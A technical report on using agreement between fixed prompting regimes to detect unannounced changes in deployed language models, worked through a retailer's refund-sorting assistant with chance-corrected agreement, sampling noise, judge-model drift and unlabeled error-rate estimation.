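# Agreement between prompting regimes as a signal that a deployed model has changed

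## Silent changes in a deployed model and the idea of comparing prompts

Agreement between prompting regimes is a proposed signal that a deployed language model has begun to behave differently. An operator puts the same questions to the model in two or more fixed ways, for example with and without its usual standing instructions, and records how often the answers match. A shift in that share suggests that something in the system has changed. The method requires no answer key. It is a form of monitoring, which means collecting data from a running system to check whether it still works as expected.

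Businesses often use language models that they don't run themselves. They send requests to a provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic through an application programming interface (API) and pick the model by name. The system behind that name can change from one month to the next. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as a change that materially affects what users see and that the provider has not publicly disclosed. Operators need a slightly wider term, so "silent change" here means any change in a deployed system's behaviour that nobody announced to the people relying on it. This includes undisclosed updates by the provider and unannounced edits by a colleague to the assistant's instructions.

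### What a deployed model consists of

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the model, a function whose parameters come from data, from the system around it: the software, data sources, infrastructure and people that make the model useful. The model is often a small part of the whole. For a language model, the main parts of the whole are the weights, the serving software, the system prompt, the tools, the settings and the scaffold.

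A model's weights are the numbers it acquired in training. A provider can train them further, replace them with those of a newer model, or quantize them, which means storing them at lower numerical precision to save money. Whether the customer can tell depends partly on the kind of model name they use. An alias such as "gpt-4o" moves to newer versions as the provider releases them, while a snapshot name such as "gpt-4o-2024-11-20" refers to one fixed version. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) classes reliance on an alias alone as a design fault for this reason. Abraham and Bucknall found that the alias "deepseek-chat" covered ten documented releases in nineteen months, and that only two of the nine providers they examined publish a central list of which snapshot each alias currently refers to. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records the moves of its alias "chat-latest", the most recent on 24 November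 2026, so these changes are not silent, though they will look silent to a team that does not read the changelog.

Serving software runs the model's weights on the provider's machines. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), groups requests into batches and distributes them over the available chips. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) report in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* that an endpoint, the address to which requests go, can pass every ordinary health check for speed and availability while changes in how the model is served alter its behaviour. In December 2025 their monitor flagged a change at the hosting company Parasail, whose staff confirmed that they had switched hardware providers after a machine failed. Errors in handling the input have similar effects. Three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in September 2026, OpenAI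 fixed a bug in image encoding that had degraded both models' understanding of images. The models' names stayed the same, and the company advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations.

The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that the operator or provider places before the user's message. It is easy to edit, and an edit can greatly change the model's behavior. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record that the company used the system prompt to give GPT-5.2 Instant a new default personality in January 2026, and had earlier edited GPT-4o's instructions so that the model would call its image-generation tool more reliably. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) counts three incidents in 2025 in which a modified system prompt reached users of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, on the social network X. According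 to the published explanations, rogue employees caused two of the incidents and a bad update caused the third.

Tools are programs that the model may call, such as a web search or a database query. The tool configuration covers which tools are available, how the software describes them to the model, and what settings they run with. Since October 2026, one of OpenAI's products for building agents has let operators replace the whole list of tools mid-session. The system behind a tool can also change. If a database team renames a field in the order records, the model receives different text even though nobody has changed the model.

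Settings include the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token, and the amount of reasoning the model does before it answers. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened the "Standard" and "Light" thinking times of GPT-5.2 Thinking in ChatGPT and accidentally shortened "Extended" as well. It restored "Extended" on 4 February. For twenty-five days, users who selected "Extended" got less thinking than before under the same label.

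The scaffold is the software around a model that supplies context, calls tools and feeds the results back. It can cause problems even when the underlying model is working properly. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints in spring 2026 to changes in its coding product, with the API unaffected. Providers also place safety filters and routing rules between the customer and the weights. For instance, Microsoft's Azure applies a content filter to OpenAI's models by default, and Abraham and Bucknall did not find this filter in OpenAI's own API.

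A snapshot name gives limited protection against these changes, since it fixes the weights at best. Abraham and Bucknall found no provider that lets an outsider confirm that the weights, system prompt and filters behind an answer are the ones the provider evaluated. The operator's software may not report an error either, because, as Naveed and colleagues point out, a system can stay available and return technically valid responses while their quality deteriorates.

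### Why reference answers are often missing

An operator that has a list of questions with reference answers, meaning answers known to be right, should check for changes by scoring the model against them every day. But reference answers often come late, cost too much or never come. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) name the lack of good reference data among the main barriers to monitoring. They draw on a literature review and three workshops that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology held in 2025.

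Open-ended tasks are one reason. There are many acceptable replies to an angry customer, so a stored example of a good reply is not enough to judge a new one. Where a right answer does exist, establishing it may take a doctor, a lawyer or an experienced claims handler, whose time is expensive. Logs of real use may also contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent. And the questions keep changing, so a reference set written in spring contains nothing about a product or policy introduced in autumn.

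Sometimes a system's advice changes the outcome that would have been used to judge it. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes this problem in hospitals, where an AI recommendation may change a patient's treatment and therefore the outcome. The same review describes a partial remedy for AI that reads medical images. An automated monitor uses a language model to extract diagnoses from radiologists' written reports and compares them with the imaging system's predictions, and clinical administrators inspect the cases where the two differ. The extracted diagnoses can also be wrong, so the operator has to check the monitor as well as the imaging system.

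Checks that need no labels are therefore in demand, but there is little evidence for monitoring methods in general. Naveed and colleagues reviewed 78 publications that present a monitoring approach or tool and found that 45 contain no formal evaluation and only nine evaluate the approach in live production. This gap is particularly evident for generative AI.

### A refund assistant under three regimes

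For example, a retailer might use a model to sort refund requests, answering each with "approve", "deny", or "refer to a person". The retailer calls the model through an API, includes its refund policy in a long system prompt, and gives the model a tool that looks up orders by number.

A prompting regime is one fixed way of putting a question to the model, including the wording, system prompt, tools, reasoning setting and scaffold. The retailer uses three. The "deployed" regime gives the model what it receives in daily use: the full system prompt, the lookup tool, and a message such as "My kettle arrived cracked, can I have my money back?" The "reworded" regime changes only the message, perhaps to "The kettle you sent has a crack in it and I would like a refund." The "bare" regime has no system prompt or tool, so a script pastes the policy, the order record and the customer's request into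 a single message. Even the bare regime still depends on the model's weights, the serving software and any filters that the provider applies.

Repeated runs of one regime still count as a single regime. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports measurements of two models, neither deliberately changed, under three conditions: exact repeats of a prompt, small changes of wording, and feeding the model's previous answer into the next prompt. In this report's terms, the exact repeats are runs of one regime, and the other two conditions are separate regimes.

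The agreement rate is the share of questions on which two regimes give matching answers at one point in time. If "deployed" and "bare" give matching answers to 180 of 200 questions this morning, their agreement rate is 90 per cent. The hope in tracking this rate is that a change will often affect the two regimes differently. An edit to the retailer's system prompt, for example, affects only "deployed".

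Something close to this happened with Grok. For *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026) repeatedly asked several models to rate the scientific credibility of an ethnonationalist claim from 0 to 100. Around the end of October 2025, Grok 4 gave scores between 10 and 92 through its web page, with a mean of 33.2. By 8–11 November, the web scores were all between 70 and 75, with a mean of 71.0. The API mean was 24.8 both times, so the gap between the two means grew from about 8 points to about 46. xAI documented no change, although on 7 November Musk had reposted a message about an update to Grok's system prompts. A customer who watched only the API would not have noticed any change. The evidence comes from one claim and, for these dates, from small exploratory samples, and outsiders cannot see every difference between the web page and the API. It still shows that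 the scores from two routes to a model of the same name can diverge in under two weeks.

The amount of reasoning can have a similar effect. In experiments on two small open models, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) found that a few hundred tokens of reasoning before the answer hid most of the drift. It recommends testing with reasoning both on and off.

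A single mismatch is weak evidence that a deployed model has changed. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a database function from Anthropic's Sonnet 4 that passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. The paper treats this as a hint of silent infrastructure changes, but chance would explain it about as well, because language models normally draw each token at random from a set of probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues note that even those probabilities fluctuate between identical requests, partly because other customers' requests share the same batch. They did find likely changes at several commercial providers, but they sampled each endpoint every hour for months.

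### Three questions and three measurements

An operator who suspects a silent change needs to find out whether behaviour has changed, which part of the system caused the change, and whether the answers are worse. A change in behaviour does not by itself show that the answers are worse, as the example of the refund assistant illustrates. Suppose that between two weekly checks someone adds two lines to the system prompt, one on lost parcels and one on repeat claims, and tells nobody. Five invented requests are enough to see the effect.

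| Request | Reference answer | Deployed, week 1 | Bare, week 1 | Deployed, week 2 | Bare, week 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unopened kettle, day 10 | approve | approve | approve | approve | approve |
| Worn shoes, day 45 | deny | deny | deny | deny | deny |
| Parcel lost in transit | approve | deny | deny | approve | deny |
| Opened headphones, fault reported | refer | refer | approve | refer | approve |
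| Second claim on one order | refer | approve | approve | refer | approve |

The agreement rate between "deployed" and "bare" is four out of five in week 1 and two out of five in week 2. A comparison over time matches today's answers against stored earlier answers to the same questions under the same regime. It shows that two of the five "deployed" answers changed and none of the "bare" answers did. Accuracy, the share of answers that match the reference answers, rises from three out of five to five out of five for "deployed". The agreement rate therefore halved because the assistant improved.

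Now suppose new weights had caused the same two corrections, both under "bare" and under the other prompt. The agreement rate would have stayed at four out of five, and only the comparison over time would have shown the change.

The steady "bare" answers in the table suggest that the cause is something only the deployed regime contains, such as the system prompt or the tool. They do not prove it, because new weights can also change how a model follows a long system prompt without changing its answers to short messages. Announcements may not identify the cause either. In its note on the February 2026 update to GPT-5.2 Instant, OpenAI promised a more measured tone and clearer answers but did not say which part of the system had changed.

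In daily operation, the retailer would not have the second column, so it could not tell from the remaining figures whether the assistant had started to pay for lost parcels as the policy requires or in violation of it.

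## Computing agreement between two prompting regimes

To compute an agreement rate, the retailer needs one label for each reply and a rule for deciding when two labels match. The refund assistant makes both easy, because every reply should contain "approve", "deny" or "refer". A script reads the label, counts a match as 1 and a mismatch as 0, and averages over the questions. Liu (2026), in *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, calls the result the pairwise agreement rate:

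agreement(i, j) = (1/N) × Σ match(i, j, x)

Here N is the number of questions, and match(i, j, x) is 1 if regimes i and j give the same answer to question x and 0 otherwise.

Suppose all three regimes agree on 170 of 200 requests. Only "deployed" and "reworded" agree on another 15, only "deployed" and "bare" on 10, and only "reworded" and "bare" on 2. No two regimes agree on the last 3. The agreement rates for the three pairs, in that order, are then 92.5, 90 and 86 per cent, with an average of 89.5 per cent.

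The retailer can get the same average by scoring each request separately. If V regimes answer a request and n of them give a particular answer, the share of matching pairs is the sum of n(n − 1) over all the answers, divided by V(V − 1). A request that gets "refer" twice and "approve" once scores (2 × 1) / (3 × 2), or one third. Averaging these scores over the 200 requests gives 89.5 per cent again, provided every regime answered every request. Both sets of figures are worth keeping, because the average can stay the same while agreement rises for one pair of regimes and falls for another, and the scores for single requests show which ones divide the regimes.

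The rule for matching answers can greatly change how much agreement rates vary. Liu tested 20 wordings of the same instruction on GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B at temperature zero. In one task, the models sorted 500 questions by the type of answer they called for, and agreement rates between pairs of wordings varied by more than 40 percentage points. In the other, the models rated 1,200 political claims on a six-step scale of truthfulness. Liu gave partial credit for near misses, scoring each pair of answers as 1 minus the ratio of their distance on the scale to the largest possible distance, and the agreement rates varied by only about 3 points. When Liu required identical answers instead, the rates ranged from 0.46 to 0.71.

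Partial credit raises the agreement expected by chance as well as the measured agreement. Two regimes that picked at random from six evenly spaced grades would score about 0.61 with partial credit and 0.17 with exact matching. Liu takes the narrow spread on the political claims as a sign of "stubborn consistency", meaning that the model gives the same wrong answer however the question is worded. However, a narrow spread only means that all pairs of wordings disagree about equally often. The exact-match rates also fit Liu's reading poorly, since even the two most similar wordings led to different grades for 29 per cent of the claims.

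### Correcting for agreement by chance

If nearly every answer in a question set is "approve", two regimes will agree often even if they disagree about every hard case. Researchers who compare human coders have long used measures that allow for this. The best known, for two coders or two regimes, is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the raw agreement rate. Pₑ is the agreement expected if each regime kept its overall proportions of "approve", "deny" and "refer" but assigned those answers to questions at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Fleiss' kappa extends this to more than two regimes by pooling their answer proportions. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the expected disagreement. It can also handle missing answers and partial credit.

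All of these measures give odd results when one answer dominates. In the invented figures below, "deployed" and "bare" each answer 200 requests with "approve" or "refer", and always differ on 20.

| Request set | Both approve | Both refer | Only deployed approves | Only bare approves | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even mix | 90 | 90 | 10 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
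| Mostly approvals | 170 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| Nearly all approvals | 180 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.905 | −0.05 |

In the last row, each regime approves 95 per cent of requests. Random assignment at that rate would produce a match with probability 0.95² + 0.05², or 0.905, slightly more than the observed agreement. Kappa is therefore negative even though the regimes agree on nine requests in ten.

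Real data show something similar. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) had people mark answers that models gave under 12 prompt templates. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, 86 per cent of questions got the same verdict, right or wrong, under all 12 templates. On the mathematics set MATH, only 68 per cent did. Yet Fleiss' kappa was slightly lower for ARC-Challenge (0.765 against 0.786), probably because the model tested on it was right about 90 per cent of the time, so agreement expected by chance was already high.

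Kappa can be useful when an operator compares question sets with different mixes of answers. A monitor that puts the same probe set (a fixed list of questions) to the model every week compares the agreement rate with its own past values, so it has less need for kappa's correction for chance agreement. Kappa also changes with the mix of answers. If both regimes began to approve more requests, kappa could fall from 0.80 to 0.44 with no increase in mismatches. The rise in approvals matters to the retailer, but the share of each answer shows it more directly. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues, 2026) uses raw agreement instead of Fleiss' kappa because of this paradox, but warns that a model that always gives one answer will also agree with itself. Using raw agreement together with the answer shares addresses both problems.

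### Separating regimes from random sampling

Kappa's correction for chance is based on how often each regime gives each answer across the questions. It does not account for the randomness in how a language model picks its words, which can produce different answers to the same question under the same regime. If "deployed" and "bare" both approve a request 70 per cent of the time and refer it otherwise, single runs of the two will match only 58 per cent of the time, although the regimes do not differ. To interpret a low agreement rate, the retailer also needs the repeat agreement, which is the share of matches between repeated runs of the same question under the same regime.

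Let pₖ be the probability that "deployed" gives answer k to a question, and qₖ the probability that "bare" does. Two independent runs of "deployed" both give answer k with probability pₖ², so they match with probability Σpₖ². For two runs of "bare" the probability is Σqₖ², and for one run of each it is Σpₖqₖ. Excess disagreement is the average repeat agreement minus the agreement between the regimes:

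½(Σpₖ² + Σqₖ²) − Σpₖqₖ = ½ Σ(pₖ − qₖ)²

The right-hand side is a sum of squares, so it cannot be negative. It equals zero only if each answer has the same probability under both regimes. So in principle, the subtraction removes the disagreement due to sampling and leaves the disagreement due to the difference between the regimes.

The retailer must estimate the probabilities from a limited number of runs. Suppose it sends one refund request ten times under each regime. "Deployed" returns 8 approvals and 2 referrals, and "bare" returns 6 approvals and 4 referrals. The agreement between regimes is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56. Squaring the observed shares gives repeat agreement of 0.68 and 0.52, which average 0.60, so the excess seems to be 0.04.

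That calculation is wrong because squaring the shares compares each run with all ten runs of its regime, including itself, and a run always matches itself. The retailer should count only pairs of different runs. "Deployed" has 8 × 7 + 2 × 1 = 58 matches among 90 ordered pairs, and "bare" has 6 × 5 + 4 × 3 = 42.

| | Squaring the shares | Distinct pairs of runs only |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat agreement, deployed | 0.680 | 0.644 |
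| Repeat agreement, bare | 0.520 | 0.467 |
| Average repeat agreement | 0.600 | 0.556 |
| Agreement between regimes | 0.560 | 0.560 |
| Excess disagreement | 0.040 | −0.004 |

The corrected excess is about zero. Because it is an estimate, it can be negative even though the true value cannot. For two identical regimes that each approve 70 per cent of the time, the faulty method would show an average excess of 0.042, almost exactly what the retailer found. Two such regimes would differ by two or more approvals in ten runs nearly half the time, so one question is not enough to tell whether the regimes differ.

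For a request as uncertain as this one, the corrected estimate has a typical error of about 0.06 with ten runs per regime. Averaging over 200 such requests reduces the error to about 0.004, which is small enough to detect an excess of 0.02. But an average excess of 0.02 could come from four requests on which the regimes always give opposite answers, or from a shift of 14 percentage points in the chance of approval on all 200. The retailer has to look at individual requests to tell which.

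Sampling noise can be larger than the effect of a prompt. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) splits the variance of model outputs into parts due to the prompt, the choice of model and repeated sampling. For fluency, the prompt accounts for about 4 per cent of the variance and repeated sampling for about 34 per cent. A comparison of two prompts on fluency with one run each would therefore mostly measure noise. Setting the temperature to zero reduces the noise but doesn't always remove it.

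*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) also measures sampling variation and the effect of wording separately. It runs one prompt with ten random seeds for the first, and 30 wordings at temperature zero for the second. If a model returns fewer than two valid answers to a question, for example because it refuses, the study records the sampling variation as undefined. Recording zero would make a model that refuses look perfectly stable.

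Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg (2025), in *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, compute Krippendorff's alpha once for repeats of the same prompt and once for paraphrases of it. For the first score, GPT-3.5 labels up to 500 texts 30 times. For the second, a paraphrasing program writes ten versions of the prompt at each of 25 settings, with higher settings producing versions further from the original. Across twelve labelling tasks, most repeat scores were above 0.8. The paraphrase scores generally fell as the wording moved away from the original, and for some tasks they fell quickly while the paraphrases were still close to it.

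Barrie and his co-authors set no minimum acceptable score, but they advise looking for a cause when either score drops below 0.8. That figure comes from work with human coders, and alpha has the same weakness as kappa when one answer dominates, so 0.8 is a poor alarm threshold for the retailer. All 3.1 million labels cost about $158, and a random 2 per cent of them, costing about $3, recovered the basic trends for most tasks.

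### Matching free text

The calculations so far assume that a script can sort each reply into a category, but real replies can be hard to sort. A script that looks for the word "approve" will miss an approval such as "Of course, we'll send your money back today."

The simplest remedy is answer extraction, in which the prompt asks for a decision in a fixed form, such as a last line reading "Decision: approve", and a script reads only that line. All regimes need the same format instruction, because otherwise a difference in format will look like a difference in judgement. Barrie and colleagues kept the format instruction constant for this reason, but with one set of British survey answers the model sometimes wrote that a text was about the environment instead of returning the code 40. The stability scores for this set were much lower until the researchers filtered out such replies.

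Filtering out unreadable replies can hide a change in the model, because a rise in such replies may be the first sign of one. The retailer can instead label them "unreadable" and report how often each regime produces them, alongside the agreement rate for the readable replies.

Rigid scoring can create much false disagreement. Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks with the 12 templates mentioned above, which differed in wording and in details like whether the options had letters or numbers. They scored the answers with conventional rules and then with a judge, a second language model that decided whether an answer meant the same as the correct one. For multiple-choice questions, the conventional rule compared the probabilities the model assigned to the listed options. Under that rule, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across templates,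 with a standard deviation of 0.28, compared with 0.005 under the judge.

A judge is not always necessary. On MATH, the conventional script, which simplified expressions and checked whether they were equivalent, gave results about as stable as the judge's. Careful extraction costs less than a judge and should be enough for three refund decisions.

Hua and colleagues also checked the judge against people, who marked 600 answers per benchmark (50 questions under each of the 12 templates). The human majority verdicts closely matched the judge's. This supports using a judge to score correctness, but deciding whether two answers match is a different task. If the correct decision is "approve", then "deny" and "refer" are both wrong, but they don't match. The judge was also given the correct answer, which the retailer's judge would not have.

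Individual answers can also change a lot while accuracy stays stable. Two regimes that are each right 80 per cent of the time could disagree on as many as 40 per cent of yes-or-no questions. In the human check, the verdict was the same under all 12 templates for 88 per cent of questions on the SimpleQA benchmark, but for only 52 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. For someone tracking agreement question by question, it is a large effect when the verdict changes on nearly half the questions in a benchmark, although Hua and colleagues present these figures as evidence that templates matter little.

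Longer replies, such as an explanation of why the retailer refuses a refund, may not reduce to a label. One option is to compare their embeddings, which are lists of numbers assigned by a program so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating LLM Consistency*, tested how well automatic measures of similarity match human judgement. They generated ten replies to each of 100 prompts with three small open models, and 2,976 participants rated pairs of replies for similarity of meaning on a six-point scale. They then compared these ratings with measures based on shared words and on embeddings.

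Over all pairs of replies, the rank correlation with human ratings was between 0.71 and 0.75 for every measure, where 1 means the same ordering. When Wu and colleagues averaged each reply's similarity to the other nine, Universal Sentence Encoder, an embedding method, did best of the existing measures, at 0.80. The measures did worse on prompts from real chatbot users than on questions about short stories. With real prompts, the correlations for pairs ranged from 0.51 to 0.70, depending on the model and the measure. The replies averaged about 53 tokens, so the results may not apply to longer replies.

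Such a correlation shows that a measure ranks pairs roughly as people do, but the retailer needs a yes or no for each pair, so it must choose a cut-off. "We can refund your kettle" and "We cannot refund your kettle" share a topic and nearly all their words, and a cut-off loose enough to accept ordinary paraphrases may accept this pair too. The safest way to set the cut-off is to label some pairs of the assistant's own replies by hand and check which ones different cut-offs misclassify.

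The retailer could also skip the cut-off and subtract the average similarity between regimes from the average similarity between repeats. If similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, as is standard, and every embedding has length one, the result equals half the squared distance between the regimes' average embeddings. This difference would miss a change that left those averages in place, such as replies becoming more varied around the same centre.

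### Using a judge model and keeping it fixed

A judge model is the most flexible way to match free-text replies because it can compare their decisions and ignore their wording. It can either compare replies in pairs or assign each reply to a category. For two regimes with ten runs each, pairwise comparison takes 190 calls per question (100 between the regimes and 45 within each), or 38,000 for 200 questions. Assigning categories takes only 4,000 calls and also avoids the contradictions that pairwise verdicts can produce. If the judge matches reply A with B and B with C but not A with C, the replies don't form categories, and the sum-of-squares identity no longer holds.

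The judge is also a language model that someone can change. *MOSS* (2026), which describes a system for monitoring search and recommendation services, lists a silent change of the judge among the system's main long-term risks. With OpenAI's o3 as the judge, changing the prompt or response format moved the AUC by about 0.04, on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means the scores separate good items from bad ones perfectly. The system therefore stores the judge's identity with the results of every run.

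Editing the judge's prompt can overturn a conclusion. In *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem*, Yuchen Zhu had ChatGPT score the same eight stored outputs from Gemini with three versions of a judging prompt. The average scores were 0, 8 and 10 out of 10. ChatGPT reported a broken layout in all eight outputs with the first version and in none with the other two. This is an extreme case from a tiny sample.

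*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) has much more data on the same problem. Li had one Gemini model score about 1,500 assistant replies and 1,500 summaries twice, the second time with a stricter scoring prompt. The two scores were identical for only 26 to 78 per cent of items, depending on the quality being scored. When Li switched to a newer, lighter Gemini model and left the prompt unchanged, 63 to 84 per cent of the scores stayed the same.

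Excess disagreement gives some protection against changes in the judge, because the same judge decides matches both within and between regimes. If the judge becomes stricter across the board, both kinds of agreement fall and much of the effect cancels out. The effect does not cancel if the judge starts to count differences of tone as mismatches. The "bare" regime lacks the system prompt that sets the retailer's tone, so its replies would match the "deployed" ones less often while still matching each other. The excess would rise even though the assistant had not changed.

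To detect a change in the judge, Li proposes having the current judge repeatedly re-score a fixed set of human-labelled items. The items and labels stay the same, so a lasting shift in the scores has to come from the judge. The set must be large enough and the checks frequent enough. With 200 labelled items and one check for every five items monitored, Li detected the switch to the newer model in all 60 simulated runs on assistant replies and in 50 of 60 on summaries. With 50 labelled items and one check for every twenty items monitored, Li detected it in 4 of 60 runs on replies and 4 of 60 on summaries. For the retailer, the set would be a few hundred pairs of replies that its staff have marked as the same decision or different ones.

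Zhu advises operators to keep the version of the judge and its prompt fixed, and never to pool scores from different versions. If the provider retires the judge model, the retailer can rescore the old replies with the new judge and recompute the earlier agreement rates, provided it has kept the full text of every reply.

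## Which changes move the agreement rate and which do not

With the probe set, the matching rule and the judge held fixed, only the answers themselves can move the agreement rate. If the runs are independent, the expected agreement rate is the sum Σpₖqₖ from the previous section, averaged over the N questions:

agreement = (1/N) × Σₓ Σₖ pₖ(x) qₖ(x)

The expected agreement rate depends only on each regime's answer probabilities, so if it shifts, at least one regime now answers differently. A steady rate does not show that the regimes are unchanged, because many different sets of probabilities give the same expected rate. The observed rate also varies by chance from week to week, so a shift in it indicates a change only if it is too large for sampling noise to explain.

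The size of a shift in the agreement rate also sets a minimum for how many answers have changed. Suppose each regime always gives the same answer to the same question unless the model changes, and agreement falls from 90 to 75 per cent. Then at least one of the two answers has changed on at least 15 per cent of the questions. The true share may be much higher, because new matches can offset new mismatches, and because the regimes still match if both switch to the same new answer.

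The runs have to be independent. Suppose "deployed" and "reworded" each approve a borderline request half the time, so independent runs match with probability 0.5. If an update made both regimes use the same sequence of random numbers, they might match every time, even though neither would approve the request more often than before. The retailer can prevent this by sending every run as a separate request and never reusing a random seed.

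Excess disagreement supports the same one-way inference, but it misses some changes that the raw rate shows. In the earlier example, both regimes approve a request 70 per cent of the time. If someone lowers the temperature and both regimes now always approve it, agreement rises from 0.58 to 1, but the excess stays at zero.

### Three changes to the refund assistant

Agreement and accuracy can differ. At the start, "deployed" agrees with "reworded" on 92.5 per cent of the retailer's 200 requests and with "bare" on 90 per cent, and it is right on 85 per cent.

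After a fraud scare, a manager adds a line to the system prompt telling the assistant to refer every request to a person. "Deployed" and "reworded" share that prompt, so their agreement rises to 100 per cent, but their accuracy drops to 10 per cent because only 20 of the 200 requests need a person. "Bare" has no system prompt, so the change doesn't affect it. If it refers 24 requests, its agreement with "deployed" falls to 12 per cent.

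A repair can lower the agreement rate. Suppose that in a different month all three regimes agree on every request but make the same mistake on 20 in every 100, because the order records show the date of purchase and the policy needs the date of delivery. An engineer corrects the lookup tool but forgets the script that pastes records into the "bare" message. This fixes 15 of the 20 errors under "deployed" and "reworded". Accuracy under "deployed" rises from 80 to 95 per cent, but its agreement with "bare" falls from 100 to 85 per cent.

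A fault in the tool could produce the same fall in agreement. Before the fault, both regimes might have answered 95 of 100 requests correctly and given the same wrong answers to the other five. If the fault then spoiled 15 of the correct answers under "deployed", agreement would fall from 100 to 85 per cent, and accuracy under "deployed" would fall from 95 to 80 per cent.

In the last case, the provider installs new weights, and the model starts to read the retailer's 30-day return window as 14 days. It now wrongly denies 20 of the 200 requests under every regime. Before the change, it approved all 20 under "deployed", 19 under "reworded" and 16 under "bare". Because the regimes now match on all 20, agreement rises slightly, while accuracy under "deployed" falls by ten points.

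| Change | Agreement, deployed and reworded | Agreement, deployed and bare | Accuracy of deployed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to refer everything | 92.5% → 100% | 90% → 12% | 85% → 10% |
| Repair of the lookup tool | 100% → 100% | 100% → 85% | 80% → 95% |
| New weights misread the policy | 92.5% → 93% | 90% → 92% | 85% → 75% |

The new weights move the answers of all compared regimes in the same way (a shared change), so every regime gives the same wrong answer (a shared error). A shared error cannot lower agreement on the questions it affects, because it keeps existing matches and turns mismatches into matches. Only comparing the model's answers over time would show the 20 changed decisions.

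### Estimating error rates from agreement

Agreement can still say something about accuracy if the operator is willing to make assumptions about how the regimes go wrong. The algebra is simplest with two possible answers, so suppose the retailer only asks whether the assistant should pay a refund automatically, yes or no. Let e₁ and e₂ be the error rates of two regimes, and e₁₂ the share of questions on which both are wrong. With only two answers, two regimes agree exactly when both are right or both are wrong. Both are right on a share 1 − e₁ − e₂ + e₁₂ of the questions. Adding the share on which both are wrong gives:

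a = 1 − e₁ − e₂ + 2e₁₂

This is the starting point of Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*. If the errors are independent, so that a mistake by one regime makes a mistake by the other no more likely, then e₁₂ = e₁e₂ and the equation factorises:

2a − 1 = (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂)

One agreement rate cannot determine two error rates, but three regimes give three equations for three unknowns. Suppose "deployed" and "reworded" agree on 74 per cent of questions, "deployed" and "bare" on 78 per cent, and "reworded" and "bare" on 71 per cent. The left-hand sides are then 0.48, 0.56 and 0.42. Multiplying the two equations that contain "deployed" and dividing by the one that does not leaves only the error rate of "deployed":

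(1 − 2e₁)² = (0.48 × 0.56) / 0.42 = 0.64

The square root is 0.8, so "deployed" is wrong on 10 per cent of questions. The same steps give 20 per cent for "reworded" and 15 per cent for "bare". None of these calculations uses reference answers.

The square root could also be −0.8, which would mean an error rate of 90 per cent. Error rates of 90, 80 and 85 per cent produce exactly the same three agreement rates. To choose between the two solutions, the retailer has to assume that each regime's error rate is below 50 per cent. With 200 questions, sampling alone also gives the estimate for "deployed" a typical error of a little over three percentage points.

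The equation doesn't hold with three possible decisions, because two wrong answers can differ from each other. To use it, the retailer would have to merge "deny" and "refer", and would then miss cases where one was mistaken for the other.

### When all regimes are wrong together

The estimate is badly wrong if the regimes share errors. Suppose new weights make all three regimes wrong on the same 10 per cent of questions but leave their errors on the other 90 per cent unchanged. The agreement rates rise to 76.6, 80.2 and 73.9 per cent. The equations then give the following error rates.

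| Regime | Error before, true and estimated | True error after | Estimated error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed | 10% | 19% | 9.0% |
| Reworded | 20% | 28% | 17.6% |
| Bare | 15% | 23.5% | 13.2% |

The true error of "deployed" nearly doubles, yet its estimated error falls by a point. If the new weights had instead made the regimes *right* together on that 10 per cent of questions, the true errors would be 9, 18 and 13.5 per cent, and all three estimates are close to those figures. The agreement rates are identical in the two cases. Even the answers could be identical, with only the correct decisions different, so adding more regimes or using a cleverer formula would not help.

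*Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) makes the same objection algebraically. Its equations include correlated errors as a separate unknown and do not relate that term to the individual error rates.

"Deployed" and "reworded" have the same system prompt and the same tool, so they will probably share more errors with each other than with "bare". *Comparing the Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Data* (2021) shows, for a closely related three-source estimate, that dependence between two sources makes both look more accurate than they are and makes the third look less accurate than it is.

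The effect can reverse a ranking. In this example, the true error rates are still 10 per cent for "deployed", 20 for "reworded" and 15 for "bare", but "deployed" and "reworded" are wrong together on 6 per cent of questions instead of the 2 per cent that independence implies. Their agreement rate rises from 74 to 82 per cent, and the other two agreement rates stay the same. The estimated error rates become 3.8 per cent for "deployed", 15.4 for "reworded" and 19.7 for "bare". "Bare" therefore looks the worst, although "reworded" makes more mistakes.

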